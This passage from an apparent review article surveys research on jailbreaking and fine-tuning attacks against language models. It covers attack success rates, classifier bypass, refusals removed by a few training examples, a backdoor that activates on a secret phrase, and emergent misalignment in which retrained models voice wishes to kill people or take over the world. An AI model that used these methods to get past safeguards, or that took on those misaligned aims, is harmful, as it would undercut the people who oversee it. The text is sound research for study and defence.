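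More recent models appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company that collects attacks through prize contests. In November, the tracker listed the chance that a single attempt would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards as 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%. According to Gray Swan's contest figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but roughly three quarters of the participants had no successful attempts.

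This is a large change from the company's first contest in September 2024. Gray Swan's chief executive said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that contestants in that first contest broke some open models within minutes and usually broke even the best-defended models within about a day. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar trend in December 2025. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

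The improvement seems to depend more on developers' effort than on how capable the models are. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies says that general capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. This fits Wei and colleagues' prediction that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. Grok's results also suggest that developers fix particular areas. The tester's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as vulnerable or more vulnerable in the other four domains.

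### How much of the resistance comes from filters

FAR.AI tested the models through their providers' public interfaces, so an attack had to get past both the model's own refusals and any filters around it. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Fable 5's clean record therefore doesn't show that the safety-tuned model would have refused the same prompts without its filters.

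AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, offers some evidence that a model's own refusals are easier to get past than the filters around it. The paper describes an automated search for inputs that get past a filter when the attacker can see only whether the filter blocked them. One target was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check conversations for dangerous content. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking these classifiers, with one fully successful attack. The search got past them, but for the model's own refusals the researchers used a basic jailbreak written by a person. They describe such jailbreaks as "much easier to develop" than attacks on the classifiers.

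For Anthropic's own study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed systems. They applied each one to 25 harmful biology requests, sampled answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and ran the exchanges through the current classifier. With AISI's method, 92–100% of the exchanges got past the classifier. The rate for one other attack was 84% on two of the three models. For some elaborate ciphers it was between 52% and 92%, though these reduced the models' accuracy by roughly a third. For most of the other jailbreaks, the classifier blocked nearly every exchange. Together with AISI's comment on the model's refusals, these results suggest that filters provided much of these products' resistance to jailbreaks, at least in biology.

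Training can make the model itself more resistant, though. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that two Qwen3.5 models resisted 98–99% of jailbreak attempts, including attacks that adapted to their answers. Their weights are public, and *aiXamine* contrasts them with models behind a provider's interface, so a provider's filter is unlikely to explain the result. But the adaptive attack dates from 2023, and developers have had years to train against it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, but FAR.AI broke its refusals with attacks that its training had not covered. Qwen3.5 might also do worse on newer attacks.

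A jailbreak that disguises text to get past a filter may show only that the filter failed to recognise the text. The safety-tuned model may also have written an answer in full before a filter blocked it. Public tests of the leading closed models rarely remove the filters, so their results may not show how the model itself behaves.

### Budgets and grading

Attack success rates depend so heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets that figures from different tests are not comparable. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could try again. *aiXamine* used both fixed attacks and an attack that revises itself after each answer. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

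| Model | Source | Fixed or single-message attacks | Adaptive attacks or conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cisco | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Cisco | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | *aiXamine* | 0.5% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | *aiXamine* | 1.2% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 | *aiXamine* | 5.1% | 80% |

Gemini 3 and GPT-5 differ by less than four percentage points on fixed attacks but by 55 points on adaptive ones. Longer conversations don't always help the attacker. Cisco found that three Amazon models were harder to break over several turns than with a single message.

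Tests also differ in what they count. Gray Swan's contests count every message as an attempt, so an attacker who succeeds on the fiftieth message has a success rate of 2%. *Jailbroken* counted a request as broken if any of 28 attacks worked on it, while FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on most requests. Suppose a domain has 72 requests, and each is broken by a different attack that works on no others. The model would fail completely by the standard in *Jailbroken* but have no universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's.

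Stating budgets in dollars doesn't make tests comparable either. AISI's search against Anthropic's classifier cost about $330, far below FAR.AI's $14,000 bound for Fable 5. But the search followed months of development and needed 660,000 queries, on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. A normal account would probably have been banned for its many blocked attempts before the search finished, and both companies have since added defences against the method. AISI also reports two scores for the same attack, based on how many specific technical details the answers contained. The score was 25.5% on average and 39.9% when AISI took the best of 50 answers to each question. Better prompting raised these to 68% and 80.4%.

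Lenient grading can inflate a success rate as much as a larger budget can. In the experiment on Llama 2-7B described earlier, a stricter judge halved the success rate. Wei and colleagues required the answer to be on topic but did not check whether it was correct. FAR.AI's standard is stricter. Three automated graders must agree that an answer complies, addresses the request and contains enough of the harmful details on a prepared list, though nobody checked whether the instructions would work. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand to check the graders, they found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so FAR.AI's counts are more likely too low than too high.

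A small grading error can matter a great deal under a different scoring rule. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and a grader wrongly flags 2.3% of its answers at random. If a test makes 100 attempts at each request and counts any flagged answer as a break, the share of requests that appear broken is

1 − 0.977^100 ≈ 0.90

Grading errors alone would make a perfectly safe model seem to fail on nine requests out of ten. FAR.AI's 75% rule prevents this, because the same attack would have to produce false alarms on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests. Single-attempt rates have no such safeguard, so with a grader of this quality, even GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% could consist entirely of mistakes. Measured differences between the best models therefore depend on how carefully someone checked the successes the grader reported.

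Even with accurate grading, these rates don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because every request in FAR.AI's set is harmful and the attacks wrap the requests in text that ordinary users have no reason to write. Even among people making malicious requests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall rate of harmful answers would depend on how many used the published attack, since it would have refused those who simply asked for help and almost always answered those who pasted in the attack.

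### How much accuracy a jailbroken model loses

An answer can pass as a successful jailbreak and still be wrong. Few researchers can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and testing them is out of the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, attacked the refusals in eight ways and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

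jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before

"Before" refers to the model without the added refusals, and accuracy under attack counts only the questions that the model answered.

All the attacks overcame the refusals in mathematics, but some reduced accuracy by up to 92%. A model that had solved 90% of the problems would solve only about 7% after such an attack. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded these attacks as complete successes. Other attacks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, including one that fills the prompt with examples of the model complying. The model therefore still had the ability, but whether an attacker could use it depended on the method. The refusals were artificial, and real safety fine-tuning might behave differently. To check this, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded maths problems to be about dangerous objects. The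 rewording triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's ordinary refusals on 92.8% of the problems.

They found that the loss was no smaller in larger models, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that it was clearly smaller in more capable ones. Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. To imitate a careful attacker, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result for each jailbreak. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. With AISI's method, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%.

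The two studies probably disagree because they used different attacks. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, the attacks that reduced performance most had another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, which could make the question unclear to any model, however capable. Zhu and colleagues inserted the question into a fixed template, and 19 of their 28 jailbreaks put it into a cipher. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the cipher, while stronger models could read it and answer normally. If so, the performance loss from ciphers should keep shrinking as models improve, but not necessarily the loss from attacks that garble the request.

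Jailbreaks impaired harder reasoning more than recall. Averaged over the models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards by 40%. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how useful a jailbroken model would be for a long project.

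Under attack, Opus 4.6 still outscored an unattacked Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. It used extended reasoning, which models learn mostly after pretraining, so the attacks evidently left some of that later training intact. The attacked model is closer to an assistant that has stopped refusing than to a base model continuing web pages.

However, a multiple-choice score doesn't measure how the model writes, and FAR.AI's graders look for technical details, not resemblance to any source. They would give the same marks to a paragraph copied from a manual in the corpus as to one the model worked out itself. Telling the two apart requires comparing the output with the corpus, as researchers do in attacks meant to extract training text.

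## Experiments that retrain a safety-tuned model

Unlike a jailbreak, retraining changes a model's weights. Anyone who can download the weights, or who pays a provider to fine-tune the model on new data, can do this, and it is a cheap way to remove refusals. Because retraining alters the model itself, people often treat the retrained model as showing what lay beneath the safety fine-tuning.

### Ten harmful examples, or none at all

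In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained Llama 2 7B chat, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their training examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers. They then sent each model 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, counting only the worst grade as harmful. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than 20 cents. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples, after only five updates to the weights, and to about 80% with 50 examples.

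Fine-tuning on examples that looked harmless also weakened the models' safety training. Ten conversations that taught GPT-3.5 a new, obedient identity raised its rate of harmful responses from zero to 87.3%, although neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 grader flagged any of the conversations. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. GPT-3.5 started higher in this test because the system prompt was different. Larger and noisier weight updates made the damage worse.

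Mixing refusals into the new data helped, but didn't fully restore the models' safety. When 100 refusals were added to 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers was 23% instead of 91.8%. When the new data was the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 refusals lowered the rate to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Testing a model after retraining can also miss the problem. Qi and colleagues trained one version to misbehave when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the phrase and 63.3% of requests with it.

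Newer models vary more in how easily retraining makes them unsafe. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried six retraining methods on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Thirteen examples were enough to make three of them much less safe, but only one of the six methods worked on Gemma 2. That method lowered the models' average score on four standard tests only slightly, from 74.7 to 73.6, so retraining can avoid most of the accuracy loss that some jailbreaks cause.

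### Why harmless training weakens refusals

It isn't obvious why training a model on harmless everyday tasks should affect how it responds to a request for a weapon. The main cause can't be a few unusual examples that push the weights in directions that conflict with safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on the examples with the most conflict, the examples with the least, and a random set, and all three damaged refusals to a similar degree.

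Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a different explanation, based on curvature. Think of the weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Moving the point in most directions hardly affects safe behaviour, but moving it in a few sensitive directions quickly makes safe answers less probable. Close to the safety-tuned model,

safety loss ≈ ½ × λ × (distance moved in the sensitive directions)²

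where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. Harmless training should nearly always miss these directions by chance. If 100 out of 7 billion directions are sensitive, a random step puts only about one part in 70 million of its squared length into them.

However, training steps are not random, and each step depends on where the earlier ones have taken the model. An invented example with two weights shows how the path can bend. Suppose that x has no effect on safety, y is sensitive, and training on the new task minimises

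L = −x − kxy

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves y at the rate kx, so at first only x changes. But x grows roughly in proportion to the training time t, so y soon starts to grow too, reaching about ½kt². Substituting this value of y into the first formula gives a safety loss of about λk²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. Springer and colleagues prove that the safety loss grows at least this fast early in training for any model that meets their conditions. This rapid growth could explain why refusals seem to fail suddenly.

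The proof relies heavily on its conditions, one of which is that the new task's curvature bends the path towards the sensitive directions. This amounts to assuming that k is not zero. The theorem shows what follows when a task is linked to safety in this way, but not that every harmless dataset has such a link.

Guo and colleagues argue that a model learns about harmful content in pretraining, and that safety fine-tuning connects that knowledge to a refusal. Training on harmless examples then disrupts the connection. In their experiments, 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. This is far more damage than training on the Alpaca dataset did to Llama 2 in 2023. In their main experiments, they did the safety fine-tuning themselves, and a company's more extensive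 training may be harder to undo.

To find where in the model refusal failed, the researchers translated its internal state after each layer into the words it would produce if processing stopped there. In the safety-tuned model, the signal for refusal words overtook the signal for compliance words in the late layers. After the harmless training, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew earlier and became stronger. The researchers then copied internal states from one version of the model into the other, one layer at a time, and found that the final layer had the most control over whether the model refused.

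In both explanations, refusals depend on a small number of directions, but the explanations conflict on curvature. Springer and colleagues' explanation requires high curvature in the safety-tuned model. Guo and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning had reduced curvature roughly a hundredfold, and that harmless training then increased it about 11-fold in the final layer. This increase could be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues' measure uses the size of the weight changes that would make a refusal more probable, and these are tiny when refusal is already almost certain. Copying internal states gives better evidence for the routing account because it shows the effect of changing the model.

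### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety fine-tuning may be easy to undo partly because it mainly changes the first few tokens of each answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, measuring how much their predictions differed at each token of the same harmful answers. The differences were large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The safety-tuned Llama started 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

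The base models needed only the opening of a refusal to seem safe. On its own, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers wrote the first words of a refusal for it, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned in pretraining that a text that opens with a refusal normally continues as one. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-tuned models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

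Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the weakness of safety tuning to its training examples. People who write demonstrations don't have an assistant start explaining a crime and then refuse to continue, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely gets feedback on how it would continue after a harmful opening. When the researchers added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, the models often became more resistant to attack.

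Retraining on harmful examples changes the first few tokens of the model's response most, so it can work very quickly. Llama 2 7B chat answered 1.5% of harmful requests before retraining, 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Refusal depends on a small part of the model's internal state. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one component involved in refusal, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several.

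These experiments are strong evidence that safety fine-tuning suppresses harmful answers without removing the ability to give them. Ten examples can't teach a model the content of 330 unrelated answers, so most of it must have been in the weights already. But the ability to refuse also survives retraining. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and starting each answer with a refusal phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers. *Minionese* (2026) cites research by Zhao and colleagues in which jailbroken models still internally represented harmful requests as harmful. Since both abilities can survive training against them, survival doesn't show which behaviour is the model's real one.

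The evidence that the safety-tuned model resembles the base model also covers only how they continue an assistant's answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the two models' predictions on harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5, which doesn't show that the safety-tuned model would write like the web if its refusals disappeared. The compression argument predicts a pull back towards the pretraining data, and some retraining does bring out memorised books, but counting harmful answers can't test for either effect.

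### Emergent misalignment

In most of these experiments, researchers successfully trained models to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues reported a stranger result in 2025, which *Nature* published in January 2026. After they trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, it started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

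According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. As a control, Betley and colleagues trained the same model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and classed 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers to the eight questions as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code model. The effect was largest when they asked the model for a wish or what it would do as ruler of the world, and almost absent when a user complained about her husband.

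Other kinds of bad training data have similar effects. OpenAI trained a model to give wrong advice on car maintenance, and it then gave a misaligned answer to somebody who needed money quickly. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts. Such rates are hard to compare because they depend on the choice of questions, the judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

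Schreiber and Goldstein also ran the largest test so far, with more than a million responses from GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion weights. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the endings from 0 to 10. To separate the effect of insecure code from the effect of retraining in general, they subtracted the average score of the model retrained on insecure code from that of the model retrained on secure code.

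Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly misaligned in both of their training runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and across the 13 models, larger models tended to show a larger effect (r = 0.67), though a few very large models drive that correlation. Training on reckless medical advice instead made all 12 open models misaligned, including the small ones.

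With insecure code, the misalignment usually appeared late in training. In the seven runs that showed it, the last version without a statistically significant effect had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. Stopping early worked much less well for medical advice, because the misalignment appeared well before the model had finished learning the task. This is probably because reckless medical advice is much closer to the behaviour the test measures.

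Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one. Under several hostile instructions, the early-stopped Qwen model gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and far above the secure-code version's 21–27%.

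### Does retraining reveal a model's true nature?

*The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (Berg and Rosenblatt, *Wall Street Journal*, June 2025) reported that twenty minutes and $10 of credits had exposed "disturbing tendencies" beneath GPT-4o's safety training. The altered model's outputs included fantasies about America's downfall and the idea of killing ethnic groups. Berg and Rosenblatt also wrote that some researchers call language models Shoggoths, after H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless monsters, a comparison that suggests a friendly mask over something alien.

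Examples of insecure code contain no plans for genocide, so when a model fine-tuned on them produces such plans, the content must come from what it had already learned. This does not show that the model had those tendencies all along and that safety fine-tuning was suppressing them.

A milder claim is that retraining removes inhibitions without making the model evil. The blog post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the insecure-code model loses the controls OpenAI added and moves back towards the original text predictor. In the post's experiment, unmodified GPT-4o rated the insecure-code model's answers as far more likely to be human-written than its own. Safety fine-tuned models have a recognisable style, which a partial return to the base model should remove. But the retrained models also become less coherent, which could make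 their answers look less like GPT-4o's without making them more like the training corpus.

Several results fit this erosion view. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Giordani and colleagues in which the internal activity of misaligned models shared a direction with that of base models (cosine similarity 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model to act like a villain, so some of the damage probably comes from retraining itself.

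The main rival explanation is that training on the new data changes which character the model plays. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this theory, called the persona selection model. Under this theory, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who gives users insecure code without warning them is more likely to be malicious or subversive than helpful, so training on such code shifts the model towards malicious characters, who also say unpleasant things about other subjects.

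Such a shift might need little data. If Wolf and colleagues' argument about prompts also applies to training, a few examples typical of a malicious character could make that character likely, even if it had almost no part in the model's earlier behaviour. This is only an analogy, because gradient descent does not literally follow Bayes' rule.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature that could push a model towards misalignment when researchers turned it up. The pretraining documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features brought misaligned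 models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

These villains come from the training corpus, but the fine-tuning data selected them, much as an attacker's prompt selects its continuation. Their appearance therefore doesn't show how common such writing is in the corpus.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results also count against the idea that training on insecure code simply removes safety fine-tuning. Their insecure-code version of GPT-4o expressed hostile wishes but still refused 98.1% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the original. If the training had removed the safety fine-tuning, the model should have stopped refusing, as GPT-3.5 did after ten harmful examples. Two base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, also became more misaligned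 after insecure code than after secure code, though each did so in only one of two runs. Base models have no safety fine-tuning, so the new data must have changed them in some other way.

How a retrained model misbehaves seems to depend on the retraining data, which suggests that retraining doesn't uncover a single hidden nature. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that models retrained on different data did badly on different questions. Domingues and colleagues, who tested 8 models and 13 datasets, found that models with similar overall rates of misbehavior can misbehave in very different ways. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, four models that started with different weaknesses gave similar patterns of unsafe answers after retraining, which the researchers attribute to the retraining data. Pretraining data seems to matter less, at least in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where four models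 pretrained on different data all became misaligned after the same kinds of fine-tuning.

The character theory is also incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that it does not predict how coherent the new character will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that retraining also damages the model's general ability to keep characters distinct and stay in one. Such damage would explain why many retrained models are hostile in one answer and pleasant in the next.

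### Asking the base model the same questions

If retraining takes a model back to its base state, the retrained model and the base model should give similar answers to the same questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They asked the base model, the instruction-tuned model and a version retrained on insecure code 24 questions, eight in each of three formats. A language model scored each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The table shows average scores for five of the plain questions and for all 24.

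| Question | Base model | Instruction-tuned | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed up with my husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| What is your wish? | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| I feel bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Making money quickly | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Average of all 24 | 91.2 | 99.7 | 92.9 |

Retraining moved the model's average score most of the way back to the base model's, but the scores on individual questions suggest that it did not restore the base state. The base model did worst on marriage and gender roles, topics on which many people on the web express harsh opinions. The retrained model did nearly as well on those as the instruction-tuned model, and did worse on wishes, boredom and money. Over all 24 questions, the correlation between the base and retrained models' scores is about −0.1, which is no evidence of a shared pattern.

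Other retrained versions resembled their base models slightly more. Across 16 combinations of model, training data and settings, the average correlation on these questions was 0.28. It was about 0.30 on two larger sets, one of 320 questions about harmful topics and one of 1,414 ordinary user questions. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between questions. On the harmful topics, the scores of all seven retrained models also differed significantly from the base model's. Even the weak correlation may arise because some questions get harmful answers from almost any model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggest checking this with a base model from another family.

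The comparison puts the base model at a disadvantage because it has not learned to answer questions. The researchers had to rewrite the prompts in a question-and-answer format for it, and some of its low scores may come from rambling or from continuing the text in another person's voice. They suggest comparing the retrained model with one that has learned to follow instructions but has had no safety fine-tuning. If the two gave similar answers, the case that retraining erodes safety fine-tuning would be much stronger. A harmlessness score would still be a crude way to compare them, because a rude forum post and a polite piece of bad advice can get the same score.

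## Experiments that change the training corpus

Researchers can directly test how the corpus affects a finished model by pretraining two models on different corpora and giving both the same later training. Any difference between the finished models, apart from random variation between runs, must come from the corpus. If the base models differ greatly but the finished models barely differ, later training has overridden most of the corpus's effect. Jailbreaks and retraining can't show what the model would have been like with a different corpus, because both start from a finished model.

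These experiments take a lot of computing because each version of the corpus needs its own pretraining run. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Researchers therefore mostly use models with 1 to 7 billion weights and train each version only once or twice. Midtraining takes less computing because it trains an existing base model on additional documents before fine-tuning, but it does not change the original corpus.

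### Removing a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train models on almost no text about biological threats. They compiled a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed every training document that contained two or more of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the main corpus. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text and tested them on harmless facts related to biological weapons.

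The usual multiple-choice test was a poor measure because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a stricter format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

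The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data. That is more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Llama 2's refusals, by contrast, largely collapsed after six updates. Restoring an ability that the weights still hold takes far less retraining than teaching a new subject, so the amount needed is evidence of whether the weights held the information to begin with.

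The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. In absolute terms, this is not a large obstacle, since an attacker who can run a hundred updates can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, because the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The protection failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, since they could still read and use facts they lacked. A harmful answer from a model with a search tool therefore doesn't show that its corpus contained the answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the abstracts.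 No defence the researchers tested held when they both retrained a model and gave it the abstracts.

These models had no instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering affects refusals. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a test of that effect, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did, compared with about 1/30 for whole-document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so a refusal isn't evidence that a model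 knows the answer.

Filtering can also miss abilities that a model works out from other text, as it did in the artificial medical world described earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* also tried removing every text in that world that mentioned a harmful outcome. Attacks then almost never succeeded, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54% because the filter also removed much of the ordinary medical knowledge.

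### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that removing abusive text from the corpus can make a model more abusive once later training is taken into account. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a cleaned web corpus plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25% and kept the amount of clean text the same.

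They then applied the same treatments to each version. One treatment, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while the model is generating text. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of each version's text from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts. The table compares the clean corpus with the 10% version.

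| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
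| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the models reflected their corpora, and the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on the clean corpus. After each treatment, the 4chan model was less toxic than the other, by a little after supervised fine-tuning and by a lot after preference training.

Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents many more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

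entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept. Pushing the model's state one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless direction, which damages ordinary writing. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push does much less damage. If toxic text is rare in the corpus, the model may never learn a distinct direction for it, so later training can't suppress toxicity without disturbing something else.

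In a tiny artificial model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, rare features became less entangled as their share of the data grew. The evidence from Olmo is weaker. Simple classifiers that read its internal activity were on average only about one percentage point more accurate at recognising toxic text in the 25% version than in the clean one, although more parts of the network had become good at it. Entanglement also can't fully explain how well steering worked, because the models' ability to recognise toxicity kept improving up to 25%, while steering worked best at 10%.

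Strong steering also made the 10% model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But on Toxigen, weak steering of the 10% model produced less toxic output than strong steering of the clean model, and it harmed text prediction less. Resistance to jailbreaks changed little. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model, a difference that could be due to chance.

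If the result holds for larger models, a finished model's politeness is not evidence that its training corpus was polite. The corpus still matters a great deal, but it can affect the finished model in the opposite way from the base model.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that clean data had a disadvantage even before later training. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety material, mainly harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers and requests paired with refusals. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe, and the models whose safety material was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. This is compatible with the 4chan result, in which the clean base model was the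 less toxic one, because raw abuse teaches a model to write abuse, whereas the rewritten material also taught it how to respond to a harmful request.

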